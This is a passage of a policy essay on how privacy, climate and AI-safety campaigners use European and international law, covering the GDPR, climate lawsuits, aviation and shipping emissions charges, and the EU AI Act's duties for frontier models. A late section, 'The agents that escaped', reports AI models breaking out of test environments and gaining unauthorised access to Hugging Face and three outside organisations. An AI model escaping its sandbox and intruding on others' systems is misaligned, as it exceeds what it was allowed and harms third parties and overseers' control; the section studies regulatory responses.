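Other governments copied European privacy law on a scale that no American campaign has matched. In *Protectors of Privacy* (2008), Newman found that far more countries had already adopted the EU's strict rules than the American approach of largely letting companies regulate themselves. More than 160 countries now have a data privacy law, including Brazil, Kenya, India and China.

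The GDPR's transfer rule also gives other countries a practical reason to copy it. If the Commission finds a country's protection adequate, companies there can handle European data without special contracts. Japan set up an independent privacy regulator and agreed to extra safeguards for European data, and the Commission approved it in 2019. But similar laws can serve different purposes. China's 2021 law borrows many of the GDPR's terms and limits what companies may do, while leaving the state wide powers of surveillance.

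California was the first state to pass a general privacy law. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, paid for a campaign to put a privacy measure on the state's 2018 ballot, and withdrew it when the legislature passed a similar law that June, a month after the GDPR took effect. The California law lets people see and delete the data that companies hold about them and refuse its sale. About twenty states now have general privacy laws, though most followed a milder model from Virginia that industry preferred. The American laws mostly let companies use personal data until someone objects, whereas the GDPR requires a legal basis for any use. Few of the American laws let individuals sue over how their data is used.

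The European example helped American campaigners at the state level. It gave state legislators a tested set of rights to copy and weakened the argument that compliance was impossible, since large companies were already complying in Europe.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. The authority said OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. It also found that ChatGPT gave false information about real people and that nothing kept young children from using it. Ten days earlier, a software fault had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations and parts of their payment details. OpenAI blocked access from Italy the day after the order.

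The authority then published a list of conditions, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April. OpenAI had added a notice explaining what data it used for training, a form that let Europeans object to this use, and a way to request the deletion of false statements about them. Italian users had to confirm that they were adults or had a parent's permission. That week OpenAI also introduced a setting, available everywhere, that kept a user's conversations out of training.

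Italy got these changes in four weeks, whereas Schrems's complaint took ten years, because Italy acted first and left the legal argument for later. OpenAI conceded fairly little, however. It did not have to retrain its models or remove Italians' data from them, and it did not agree that its training had been illegal. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, which the company challenged in court.

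Campaigners and regulators elsewhere have similarly won delays or better terms from AI companies with European users, but have not stopped them from training on those users' posts. Meta postponed training its models on Europeans' public posts in June 2024, after noyb complained in eleven countries and the Irish regulator intervened. Meta went ahead in May 2025 with clearer notices and an easier way to object, and a German court declined to stop it. In August 2024 the Irish regulator took X to court over the posts it was using to train its chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop using some of them.

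The Chinese company DeepSeek behaved more like Clearview, telling the Italian authority in January 2025 that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered a block. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores. Regulators can reach a company with no European offices if it relies on another company that has them.

The newest complaints concern people who help build AI models. In the autumn of 2026, noyb filed five against Scale AI, an American company that pays freelancers to produce training data. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* accuses the company of illegal surveillance.

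Data protection law applies to AI companies only when they use personal data. A regulator can ask where a model's training data came from or whether children use the model, but a model that helps someone make a weapon may still comply with the GDPR. Campaigners on catastrophic risk need a law written to address it, such as the EU's AI Act.

### Lobbying over the European rules

Campaigners who rely on European law are vulnerable if Europe weakens it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would make it easier for companies to train AI on personal data without asking for consent. In September 2026 noyb published a leaked proposal from Ireland, which was chairing the member states' negotiations, and said it put AI companies' profits ahead of fundamental rights. Noyb opposes the changes, and the text was unfinished. But European governments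 now worry about falling behind in AI, which makes them more receptive to American companies than they were after Snowden's disclosures.

American groups have also sought stricter European rules that privacy campaigners oppose. Thorn, a child safety organisation, sells software that detects images of child abuse. It lobbied for a 2022 Commission proposal that could have forced messaging services, including encrypted ones, to scan private messages for such images. Thorn stood to gain customers from the law, though child protection groups with no commercial interest supported it too. Social Cyber Institute's *Navigating the AI Policy Crisis*, a set of case studies compiled with generative AI, puts the number of Thorn's meetings with EU lawmakers in 2021 at about 20. More than a hundred organisations campaigned against the proposal, and hundreds of security researchers warned that nobody could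 scan encrypted messages safely. The messaging service Signal said it would leave the EU rather than weaken its encryption. In late 2025 the member states dropped mandatory scanning, but by July 2026 they and the Parliament had not agreed on a permanent law.

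## Climate: courts, aviation and shipping rules, and American states

Privacy campaigners worked mainly through the EU's legal system. Climate campaigners have spread their efforts more widely because no single venue covers the problem. Almost every government joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, but each sets its own target, and none can force another to meet its target. Campaigners and sympathetic governments have therefore turned to national and international courts, rules on air and sea transport, and American states whose governors disagreed with the president. They did best where judges had authority over the defendant and worst where the United States threatened to retaliate.

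### The Dutch government and the 25% target

Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, and 886 citizens sued the Dutch government in 2013. In June 2015 a district court in The Hague ordered the government to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by 2020. Existing policies would have cut them by 17% at most.

The judges' figure came from the UN's panel of climate scientists, which had concluded in 2007 that rich countries needed to cut emissions by 25 to 40% by 2020 to have a good chance of limiting warming to two degrees. Dutch ministers had endorsed that range at UN meetings and had aimed for 30% until 2011. Urgenda was practising what Keck and Sikkink called accountability politics, but in a court that could issue an order.

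The government objected that the Netherlands produces only about 0.5% of the world's emissions, so the extra cut would make no measurable difference. The courts replied that every country could make this argument and that each is responsible for its own share. The government also argued that elected politicians should set climate targets, which is a serious objection because these targets affect taxes, jobs and energy bills. The judges partly met it by setting only a minimum cut and letting the government choose the measures. The Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2019, relying on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

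The Dutch government closed a coal power station in Amsterdam years earlier than planned and adopted other measures. It complied with the judgment, as emissions in 2020 were about 25% below the 1990 level, but the pandemic and a mild winter helped, and emissions rose again in 2021. The judgment had a clearer effect on other courts. In 2021, Germany's constitutional court ruled that the country's climate law left too much of the burden to future generations, and the German government soon raised its 2030 target for emissions cuts from 55% to 65%.

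### Shell

Milieudefensie, another Dutch environmental group, then tried a similar argument against a company. In May 2021 the district court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its net carbon dioxide emissions to 45% below their 2019 level by 2030. The order also covered emissions from customers burning Shell's fuel, but Shell only had to make its best efforts to reduce those. Six months later Shell announced that it would move its headquarters to London, saying it wanted a simpler share structure. The case continued after the move.

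The appeal court overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions, but found no scientific consensus on the percentage by which a single company must cut them. It also doubted that an order covering customers' emissions would work, since customers could buy the same fuel from another supplier. Urgenda had won using a target that the government had already accepted, but there was no agreed target for an oil company. Opponents of SB 1047 had similarly objected that there were no agreed standards for auditing AI models.

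Setzer and Higham (2026) report in *Global Trends in Climate Litigation* that Milieudefensie has appealed to the Supreme Court and filed a second case over Shell's investment in new oil and gas fields. The appeal judges had remarked that such investments might conflict with the company's duty.

### Claimants who crossed a border

In 2020 Switzerland's highest court dismissed a case by the KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of more than 2,000 older women who argued that heatwaves put them at particular risk. The group then took its case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints against its 46 member states from people who have failed in their national courts. In April 2024 the court ruled by 16 votes to 1 that Switzerland had violated their right to private and family life. According to Setzer and Higham, the judgment requires governments to work out a national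 carbon budget or equivalent and set targets consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C.

The Strasbourg court relies on a committee of governments to see that members carry out its judgments. In June 2024 both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared that the country had already done enough, and the Swiss government largely agreed. The committee kept the case open. The women had won their case but had not got the policy change they wanted.

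On the same day, the court dismissed a case that six young people in Portugal had brought against their own country and 32 others. The judges held that the six should have tried the Portuguese courts first, and that the other governments had no jurisdiction over people living in Portugal. The ruling closed a route that appealed to campaigners because it would have let the citizens of one country challenge the policies of many.

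People harmed by climate change have found it easier to get a hearing in a company's home country. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, sued the German energy company RWE over a glacial lake that threatened to flood his house. A German court dismissed his claim in May 2025 because the risk to his house was too low, but it accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable for damage abroad. In December 2025 a Swiss court agreed to hear a claim by four Indonesian islanders against the cement producer Holcim, relying partly on the KlimaSeniorinnen judgment. More than 100 Filipinos have sued Shell in London over a typhoon, and Pakistani farmers have sued RWE and Heidelberg Materials in Germany over the 2022 floods. No court has yet ordered a company to pay in a case of this kind.

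### The students and the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's highest court, decides disputes between states only if both sides accept its authority. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in 1986. An advisory opinion doesn't require this consent because there is no defendant. The General Assembly, or another authorised UN body, asks the court a legal question, governments submit their arguments, and the judges answer. The opinion is not binding, but the judges are interpreting law that already binds states, so lawyers and diplomats can use their answer in national courts, negotiations and later lawsuits.

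Campaigners cannot ask the court for an opinion, so they need a government to put the question to the General Assembly. Twenty-seven law students at the University of the South Pacific in Vanuatu began lobbying governments in the region to do this in 2019, according to Health Policy Watch's *UN backs landmark ICJ climate crisis ruling defying US and petrostates*. Vanuatu took up the idea in 2021 and spent 18 months gathering support. Governments that would have fought a binding rule had less reason to oppose a request for an opinion, and the Assembly made the request in March 2023 with no votes against it.

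The International Court of Justice's advisory case on climate change drew 96 states and 11 international organisations, more than any of its earlier advisory cases. In July 2025 the judges unanimously found that countries must protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions and may be legally responsible if they fail to, according to IISD's *UN initiates follow up to ICJ opinion on climate change*. The duty includes regulating private companies. It rests on customary international law as well as on treaties. Because customary law also binds countries that leave a treaty, the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, which took effect in January 2026, does not remove the duty.

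Vanuatu then drafted a General Assembly resolution to welcome the opinion. Its partners included Kenya, Singapore and the Netherlands (Vanuatu Prime Minister's Office, *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution On ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, 2026). The United States reportedly pressed other countries to oppose the resolution and to demand that Vanuatu withdraw it (Inside Climate News, *U.N. General Assembly Embraces Court Opinion*). Vanuatu went ahead with the resolution but softened the text.

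On 20 May 2026 the Assembly adopted the resolution by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. China voted in favour. Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen voted against. The resolution is not binding, but it asks the UN Secretary-General to report on ways to advance compliance and puts the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session.

National judges had already begun to use the opinion. In January 2026 the district court in The Hague ordered the Dutch government to strengthen its climate targets and prepare a plan to protect Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. The court drew on both the Strasbourg judgment and the ICJ opinion, and the government has appealed. A Brazilian judge cited the opinion the next month when ordering a man to restore 145 hectares of illegally cleared rainforest. Setzer and Higham caution that judges have so far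 mostly used such opinions to reinforce conclusions they could already base on domestic or regional law.

### How often climate lawsuits succeed

Setzer and Higham count more than 3,600 climate cases in 62 countries from 1986 to the end of 2025. More than half (2,078) were in the United States. Since 2015, 215 cases against governments have reached a country's highest court, and more than half ended in favour of climate action. But most of those cases concerned a particular project or decision. Challenges to a government's whole climate policy, like Urgenda's, have failed more often than they have succeeded.

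| Type of case | Filed 2015–2025 | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge to a government's whole climate policy | At least 163 | 18 wins and 31 losses in the highest courts |
| Demand that a company change its overall emissions policy | At least 25 | No lasting win |
| Claim for damages from large emitters over climate change | At least 43 | No win on both the law and the facts |
| Complaint about misleading climate claims | At least 226 | Claimants won more than 65% of decided cases |

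The climate lawsuits that would require the least of companies have been the most successful. In October 2025, for example, a Paris court found that TotalEnergies had misled consumers by overstating its commitment to carbon neutrality while expanding oil and gas production. Such rulings can backfire, because some companies have stopped publicising their green projects or dropped them.

Lawsuits also affect companies before judgment. A 2024 study by Sato and colleagues, cited by Setzer and Higham, found that a company's share price fell by about 0.4% on average after a new case or an unfavourable ruling, with the largest falls among major fossil fuel producers. Investors can take this as a warning, but the loss is too small to make an oil company change its business.

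The evidence on policy is stronger. Rulings against governments led to new climate legislation in Ireland, Germany, the Netherlands and South Korea, but compliance can be slow. In August 2024, South Korea's constitutional court gave the legislature until the end of February 2026 to set emissions targets for 2031 to 2049. The legislature missed the deadline, partly because of the political crisis around the president's impeachment. Still, a lawyer for the young claimants thinks the government's 2035 target, a cut of 53 to 61% from 2018 levels, would have been weaker without the ruling.

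These figures depend on which outcomes researchers count as good for the climate, and the databases behind them have probably missed many cases in poorer countries. The figures also count court judgments, which are much easier to find than changes in emissions. Governments that lose in court and then comply tend to be those whose voters already supported climate action, so the effect of a ruling is difficult to separate from that of public opinion. Setzer and Higham acknowledge that researchers cannot yet say confidently when lawsuits produce real change.

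Opponents of climate action use the courts and legislatures too. They filed about 12% of climate cases in 2025. Politicians in the United States, New Zealand and the German state of Bavaria have proposed laws to shield companies from climate claims. The US Supreme Court has agreed to hear an appeal by oil companies against a lawsuit from Boulder County, Colorado, and a ruling for the companies could end many similar American cases.

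### Europe's charge on foreign airlines

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 left emissions from international aviation to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, which made little progress. The EU eventually acted alone, and from January 2012 it required airlines to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted on any flight that landed or took off in the EU. A flight from San Francisco to London needed permits for the whole journey, including the part over America. Airlines got most of the permits free, so the cost came to a few euros per passenger.

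American airlines challenged the rule in London, and the case went to the EU's Court of Justice. In December 2011 the judges upheld the rule, reasoning that an airline that chooses to land in Europe accepts European rules there.

Other governments then opposed the charge politically. China told its airlines not to pay without permission and held up orders for Airbus planes. India refused to cooperate, and more than twenty governments met in Moscow to discuss countermeasures. Airbus and several European airlines wrote to their own governments to warn of a trade war. In the United States, the Senate passed a bill without opposition that let the transport secretary forbid American airlines to comply. If the secretary had done so, those airlines would have had to break either European or American law.

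President Obama signed the bill on 27 November 2012, although he generally supported action on climate change. The European Commission had already given way two weeks earlier, proposing to suspend the charge for a year on flights to and from the rest of the world to give ICAO time to agree on a global scheme. The transport secretary never had to use the new power.

In 2016 ICAO adopted a scheme under which airlines buy credits from projects that are supposed to reduce emissions elsewhere. It covers only the growth of international emissions above a baseline, and countries could stay out until 2027. The EU repeatedly extended the exemption for long-haul flights but kept the charge on flights within Europe, whatever the airline's nationality. The threat of a European charge probably helped get a global scheme adopted, but the ICAO scheme is much weaker than the one the EU suspended.

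### The shipping framework

Ships produce about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, can make rules by majority vote, so a few opponents should not be able to block them. Campaigners against autonomous weapons would like a similar procedure. In April 2025, IMO members approved the draft Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16, according to S&P Global.

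The framework set two levels of targets for cleaner fuel, starting in 2028. Ships that missed either level would have to buy "remedial units", at a higher price if they missed both. The money would go into a fund, partly to help developing countries switch to cleaner shipping. Pacific island states had wanted a flat charge on all emissions and saw the framework as a compromise.

The members still had to adopt the framework by a two-thirds majority. In September 2025 the United States threatened supporters with tariffs, visa restrictions and port charges, as Bloomberg Government's *US Weighs Tariffs If Global Ship Emissions Charges Are Approved* (2025) reported. A joint statement by three cabinet members on 10 October added possible sanctions on officials and a ban on their countries' ships in American ports, according to gCaptain. Members of Congress also wanted to use the trade talks then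 under way. A letter published by the Office of Senator Rick Scott urged the administration to "immediately apply trade leverage" to countries that supported the framework.

A week later IMO members voted by 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year, according to DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year* (2025). A motion to adjourn needed only a simple majority, and it let nervous governments avoid voting on the framework itself. Greece and Cyprus, EU members with large shipping industries, abstained even though the EU supported the framework.

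The draft was still under consideration after a session in the spring of 2026, but members did not adopt it at another session in London that ended on 4 December. They agreed instead on an outline for a new text, to be negotiated in April 2027. According to Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, the new rules would take effect in 2029, with the first compliance period starting in January 2030. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said that forcing a vote could have damaged the unity that members will need to implement the rules.

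The outline is weaker than the framework. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that a single set of targets would replace the two levels at first, then split into two later. The outline doesn't specify the targets or the date of the split. Shipowners could also invest in cleaner shipping and keep the returns instead of paying into the fund, an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. A company could then profit from missing its target. Tuvalu's foreign minister, Simon Kofe, said that island states were willing to "bring the fight elsewhere", for example to the ICJ.

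Most countries still support the framework's main features, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). Majority voting did not protect that support, because the United States could punish governments individually for how they voted. Small countries that earn money by registering foreign ships were especially vulnerable to a ban from American ports.

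Europe's charge on shipping has lasted, however. Since January 2024 the EU has required large ships of any nationality to pay for all their emissions between European ports and for half their emissions on voyages to or from other regions. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, wants IMO rules to replace regional charges so that its members do not pay twice. The European charge has therefore given the industry a reason to support a global one.

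### American states after the federal withdrawals

President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. The same day, the governors of California, New York and Washington founded the United States Climate Alliance, which promised to pursue the American target anyway. It now has 24 members, which together have more than half of the country's population. Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025 and a year later announced that the country would also leave the 1992 UN climate convention, the treaty underlying the Paris Agreement.

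American states cannot join treaties, but they can cooperate with foreign governments. California linked its carbon market to Quebec's in 2014, which lets companies in either place use permits from the other. The Trump administration sued in 2019, arguing that California was conducting its own foreign policy, and a federal judge rejected the claim in 2020.

The alliance has reported that its members cut their emissions to 24% below the 2005 level while their economies grew by about a third. Much of that reduction would have happened without the alliance. Emissions were already falling before 2017, and cheap natural gas also replaced coal in states that were not members.

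The evidence is better for the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, which has required power plants in several northeastern states to buy carbon permits since 2009. Murray and Maniloff estimated in 2015 that the region's emissions would have been 24% higher without the programme, and that it accounted for about half of the region's reduction. Fell and Maniloff later found that power plants in neighbouring states produced more electricity as a result, which offset part of the gain. Membership also depends on state politics. Virginia left at the end of 2023, and Pennsylvania gave up its plan to join in 2025.

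States could replace only part of what the federal government might do. Hultman and colleagues (2020) projected that existing state, city and company policies could bring national emissions to 25% below their 2005 level by 2030. Broader policies could bring them to 37% below, and with federal support they could reach 49% below. These projections assume that states keep their promises, which they do not always do. In October 2025 a judge ordered New York to issue overdue rules under its 2019 climate law, and the state appealed.

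The second Trump administration has attacked state policies more directly. Federal law lets California set stricter car standards than the rest of the country if Washington approves, and other states can copy them. In June 2025 Trump signed a resolution of Congress that cancelled the approval for California's plan to end sales of new petrol cars by 2035. California and other states sued. The Justice Department has sued New York and Vermont over laws that make fossil fuel companies pay for climate damage. As in the fight over state AI laws, the states have to defend in federal court policies they have already adopted.

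Campaigners and states have responded with lawsuits of their own. Cases opposing the weakening of climate policy made up about 20% of American climate cases filed in 2025, compared with 13% during Trump's first term, according to the Grantham Research Institute (2026).

### When a powerful state pushes back

The measures that changed behaviour were ones that governments and companies could not easily avoid. The Dutch government obeyed its own Supreme Court, and shipping companies pay the European charge because they need to use European ports. Switzerland had accepted the authority of the Strasbourg court, but its politicians could disregard much of the judgment because the court could not impose a penalty that mattered to them.

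The United States stayed outside the landmine treaty but didn't threaten the countries that joined, since the ban cost American companies almost nothing. It resisted the aviation and shipping charges much harder because they would have cost American companies money, and it did so under presidents with opposite views on climate change. A president's support for climate policy is therefore a poor predictor of how the United States will react to a foreign rule that makes American companies pay. Trump's tariff threats over digital regulations fit the same pattern.

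American retaliation works by threatening a rule's supporters with economic harm. Airbus did not help write the aviation charge, but it stood to lose orders from China, and its warnings helped change European policy. The United States individually threatened governments that voted for the shipping framework with tariffs and port bans, and nobody had promised to share their losses if it followed through. A larger coalition may not solve this problem unless its members agree in advance to support those whom Washington singles out.

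The EU's shipping charge suggests another way to limit retaliation. It covers only half of a voyage to or from another region, while the aviation charge covered the whole flight. American shipping companies carry little of the trade with Europe, and for most customers the charge is a small part of the freight bill. These features made the charge a less obvious target. A European rule aimed at a handful of well-known American companies would be much harder to keep out of a trade dispute.

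## The European Union's rules for the largest AI models

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the developers of the largest AI models, a handful of well-known companies, most of them American. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines and sales bans. The Act is probably the strictest law on catastrophic AI risk now in force. European negotiators settled its main terms in December 2023, two months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, so it was not defeat in California that took American campaigners to Brussels.

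### How frontier models got into the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal would have regulated AI according to its use. It would have banned a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour, and set strict conditions for "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which have no single use.

The Future of Life Institute, the American non-profit behind the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, lobbied from 2021 to include these models. European digital rights groups and academic researchers later made the same case. They argued that if only the businesses using a model had duties, a small software company would have to answer for faults that only the model's developer could find or fix.

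ChatGPT gave the subject a much larger audience at the end of 2022. In *Empires of Exceptionalism*, a critical study of the Act, Lee-Makiyama and Lozano compare ChatGPT's effect on European governments to that of Sputnik and think the law might have failed without it. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to make developers assess and reduce the risks of their models.

Companies resisted this throughout, as Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. Opposition from three large governments was a greater threat to the campaign. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers write their own codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. They hoped that Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha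 in Germany would catch up with the American companies. They also wanted the law to regulate uses rather than the technology, a position Andrew Ng later took in arguing against SB 1047.

The negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December after three days of talks. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have to disclose some information, but only developers of the most powerful models would have to manage large-scale risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047. At the time, GPT-4 and perhaps one or two other models exceeded the Act's threshold.

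### What the largest developers have to do

All developers of general-purpose models must document how they built their models, give technical information to businesses that build on them, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models above the threshold must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce any "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

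A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission that a model has reached the threshold, but can argue that the model is not dangerous. The Commission can also add a smaller model to the group because of its abilities or the number of people who use it, according to *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The compliance company Secure Privacy estimates that the threshold covers 5 to 15 developers worldwide.

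The Act describes these duties only briefly and leaves the detail to a code of practice. Independent experts began drafting the code on 30 September 2024, the day after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and about a thousand organisations and individuals took part. Yoshua Bengio, who had endorsed the Californian bill, led the group on reducing technical risks. The Commission published the code in July 2025.

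The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a developer to adopt a written framework for deciding how much risk is acceptable. For each model, the developer must consider four dangers: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control, and large-scale manipulation of people. By the time it releases the model, it must send the AI Office a report that includes the test results and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer can show that the model is as safe as an earlier one that passed, or cannot find qualified evaluators. A developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report a major disruption of critical infrastructure.

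The code therefore contains much of what supporters of SB 1047 had wanted, including outside testing. It does not require developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model. Like SB 53, it lets each developer choose its level of acceptable risk, but unlike California's attorney general, the AI Office can question that choice.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the 26 companies on the first list of signatories in August 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The list included no Chinese developer.

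### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission could not penalise anyone until 2 August 2026. Since then, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or hire experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in Europe or have the model withdrawn.

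The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI reportedly had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025, so a fine this December could reach about $390 million. The limit in 2027 would depend on revenue for 2026, which will be much higher. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter. A full year at that rate would allow a fine of up to $1.2 billion, about a ninth of OpenAI's adjusted loss of $10.9 billion in that quarter. An order to stop selling a model in Europe would probably worry the company and its investors more.

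On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers before the office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had dealt with developers very cooperatively until then, and that the largest ones received extra questions about risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

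The AI Office has also set up a complaint tool and a separate tool for whistleblowers. Campaigners can use both to submit evidence, but the AI Act gives them no way to make the AI Office act against a developer, whereas Max Schrems could take a privacy regulator to court. A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel first met in person on 23 November. Campaigners may find it more useful to persuade those scientists than to file complaints.

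### The agents that escaped

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the companies when she described the requests in October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers run models in environments that the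 models cannot break out of.

The Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not accused either company of breaking the law.

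The incidents also exposed a weakness in the reporting rule. The Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay but does not make clear how serious an incident must be, so a developer that decides this for itself can keep the regulator uninformed without clearly breaking the law. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach, though Hennis (2026) doubts that it had to in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks it did but that similar incidents in future might not qualify. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI did not formally report another security incident, known as RubyGems.

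### Whether the Act covers models inside a company

Virkkunen has said that the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Some lawyers doubt this because both escapes happened during tests, and the Act excludes some research and testing. It does not apply to models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, or to research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service.

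The exclusion for science probably does not protect the companies. Pistillo, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) that the Act treats product-oriented research differently from scientific research. He bases the distinction on EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a small model built to study how AI can go wrong would qualify for the exclusion, but a model that a company uses to improve its next product would not. Pistillo concedes that the line is unclear, because some pure science is enormous, like the particle collider at CERN, and general discoveries about AI often end up in products.

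The exclusion for testing is a better defence. Pistillo thinks it ends as soon as employees start using a model in their work, even if the company never sells it. But the law firm Weil, in *Are you a GPAI model provider?*, advises that the Act generally doesn't cover models used only inside a company, unless the model is essential to a product or service or affects people's rights. Those exceptions could matter here, because developers increasingly use internal models to build the ones they sell, and an agent that breaks into other people's systems may well affect their rights.

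The case against OpenAI may depend on which model was responsible. According to OpenAI's own report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role, as Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. If that model was still in testing, the exclusion seems to apply to it. The Commission could reply that once the Act applies to a model, the duty to manage risk covers its whole life, including development. The exclusion also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials, and neither company planned to attack anyone.

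Bloomberg's sources also suggested arguing that the escapes show a failure to assess risks during internal research. This would let the Commission examine the companies' general safety practices, which also affect the models they sell, without first proving that the Act covers unreleased models. It looks like the safer approach, though it could leave that question undecided.

Whether the Act covers models before release matters because companies often use their best models internally for months first. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. If the Commission loses its argument that it does, the Act will not apply when developers know least about what a new model can do. California's SB 53 is weaker overall, but it explicitly covers risks from internal use.

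### Does a rule in Brussels change conduct in California?

In August 2022, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, predicted that the AI Act would have some Brussels effect, mainly because large American companies would apply its rules for high-risk systems worldwide. ChatGPT had not yet been released, and the Commission's proposal had no rules for general-purpose models.

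Companies have a good reason to keep to one worldwide standard for frontier models. A developer trains a model once, at great expense, and the results of a safety test are the same in Paris and San Francisco. If the code leads a company to protect its model from theft, the company protects the copy in an American data centre too. But varying a product after training costs little. A company can delay a release, switch off a feature or add a filter in one region, as Meta did when it offered users a choice about personalised adverts.

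Companies have withheld or delayed AI products in Europe several times.

| Product | Available elsewhere | Available in the EU | Main law at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy |
| Meta's Llama models that read images | September 2024 | Licence excludes European companies and individuals | Privacy |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | April 2025 | Competition |
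| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | OpenAI named none |

The Act's rules on general-purpose models did not yet apply to any of these releases, so the releases are evidence about European digital law in general, but they do show that leaving Europe is a real option. Weil advises American developers who want to stay outside the Act to exclude European use in their contracts, much as Meta's licence did. Every company that does this weakens the Brussels effect, and open models are the easiest to withhold because their developers earn little from them directly.

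Companies' safety frameworks offer mixed evidence of the code's influence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs in 2023 and 2024, before the code existed, and its drafters borrowed from them. The EU's rules may have influenced two later changes. xAI adopted its framework in August 2025, the month the duties took effect, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks that September, two months after the code listed it. But OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own list in April 2025, when a draft of the code already included manipulation. In February 2026, six months after the duties took effect, Anthropic dropped its voluntary promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind.

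Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has also required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, so it is hard to credit either law with a particular change. Under the EU rules, developers send their most detailed reports to the AI Office, which does not have to publish them. An American campaigner may therefore learn more from the weaker law at home, unless European officials act on the reports.

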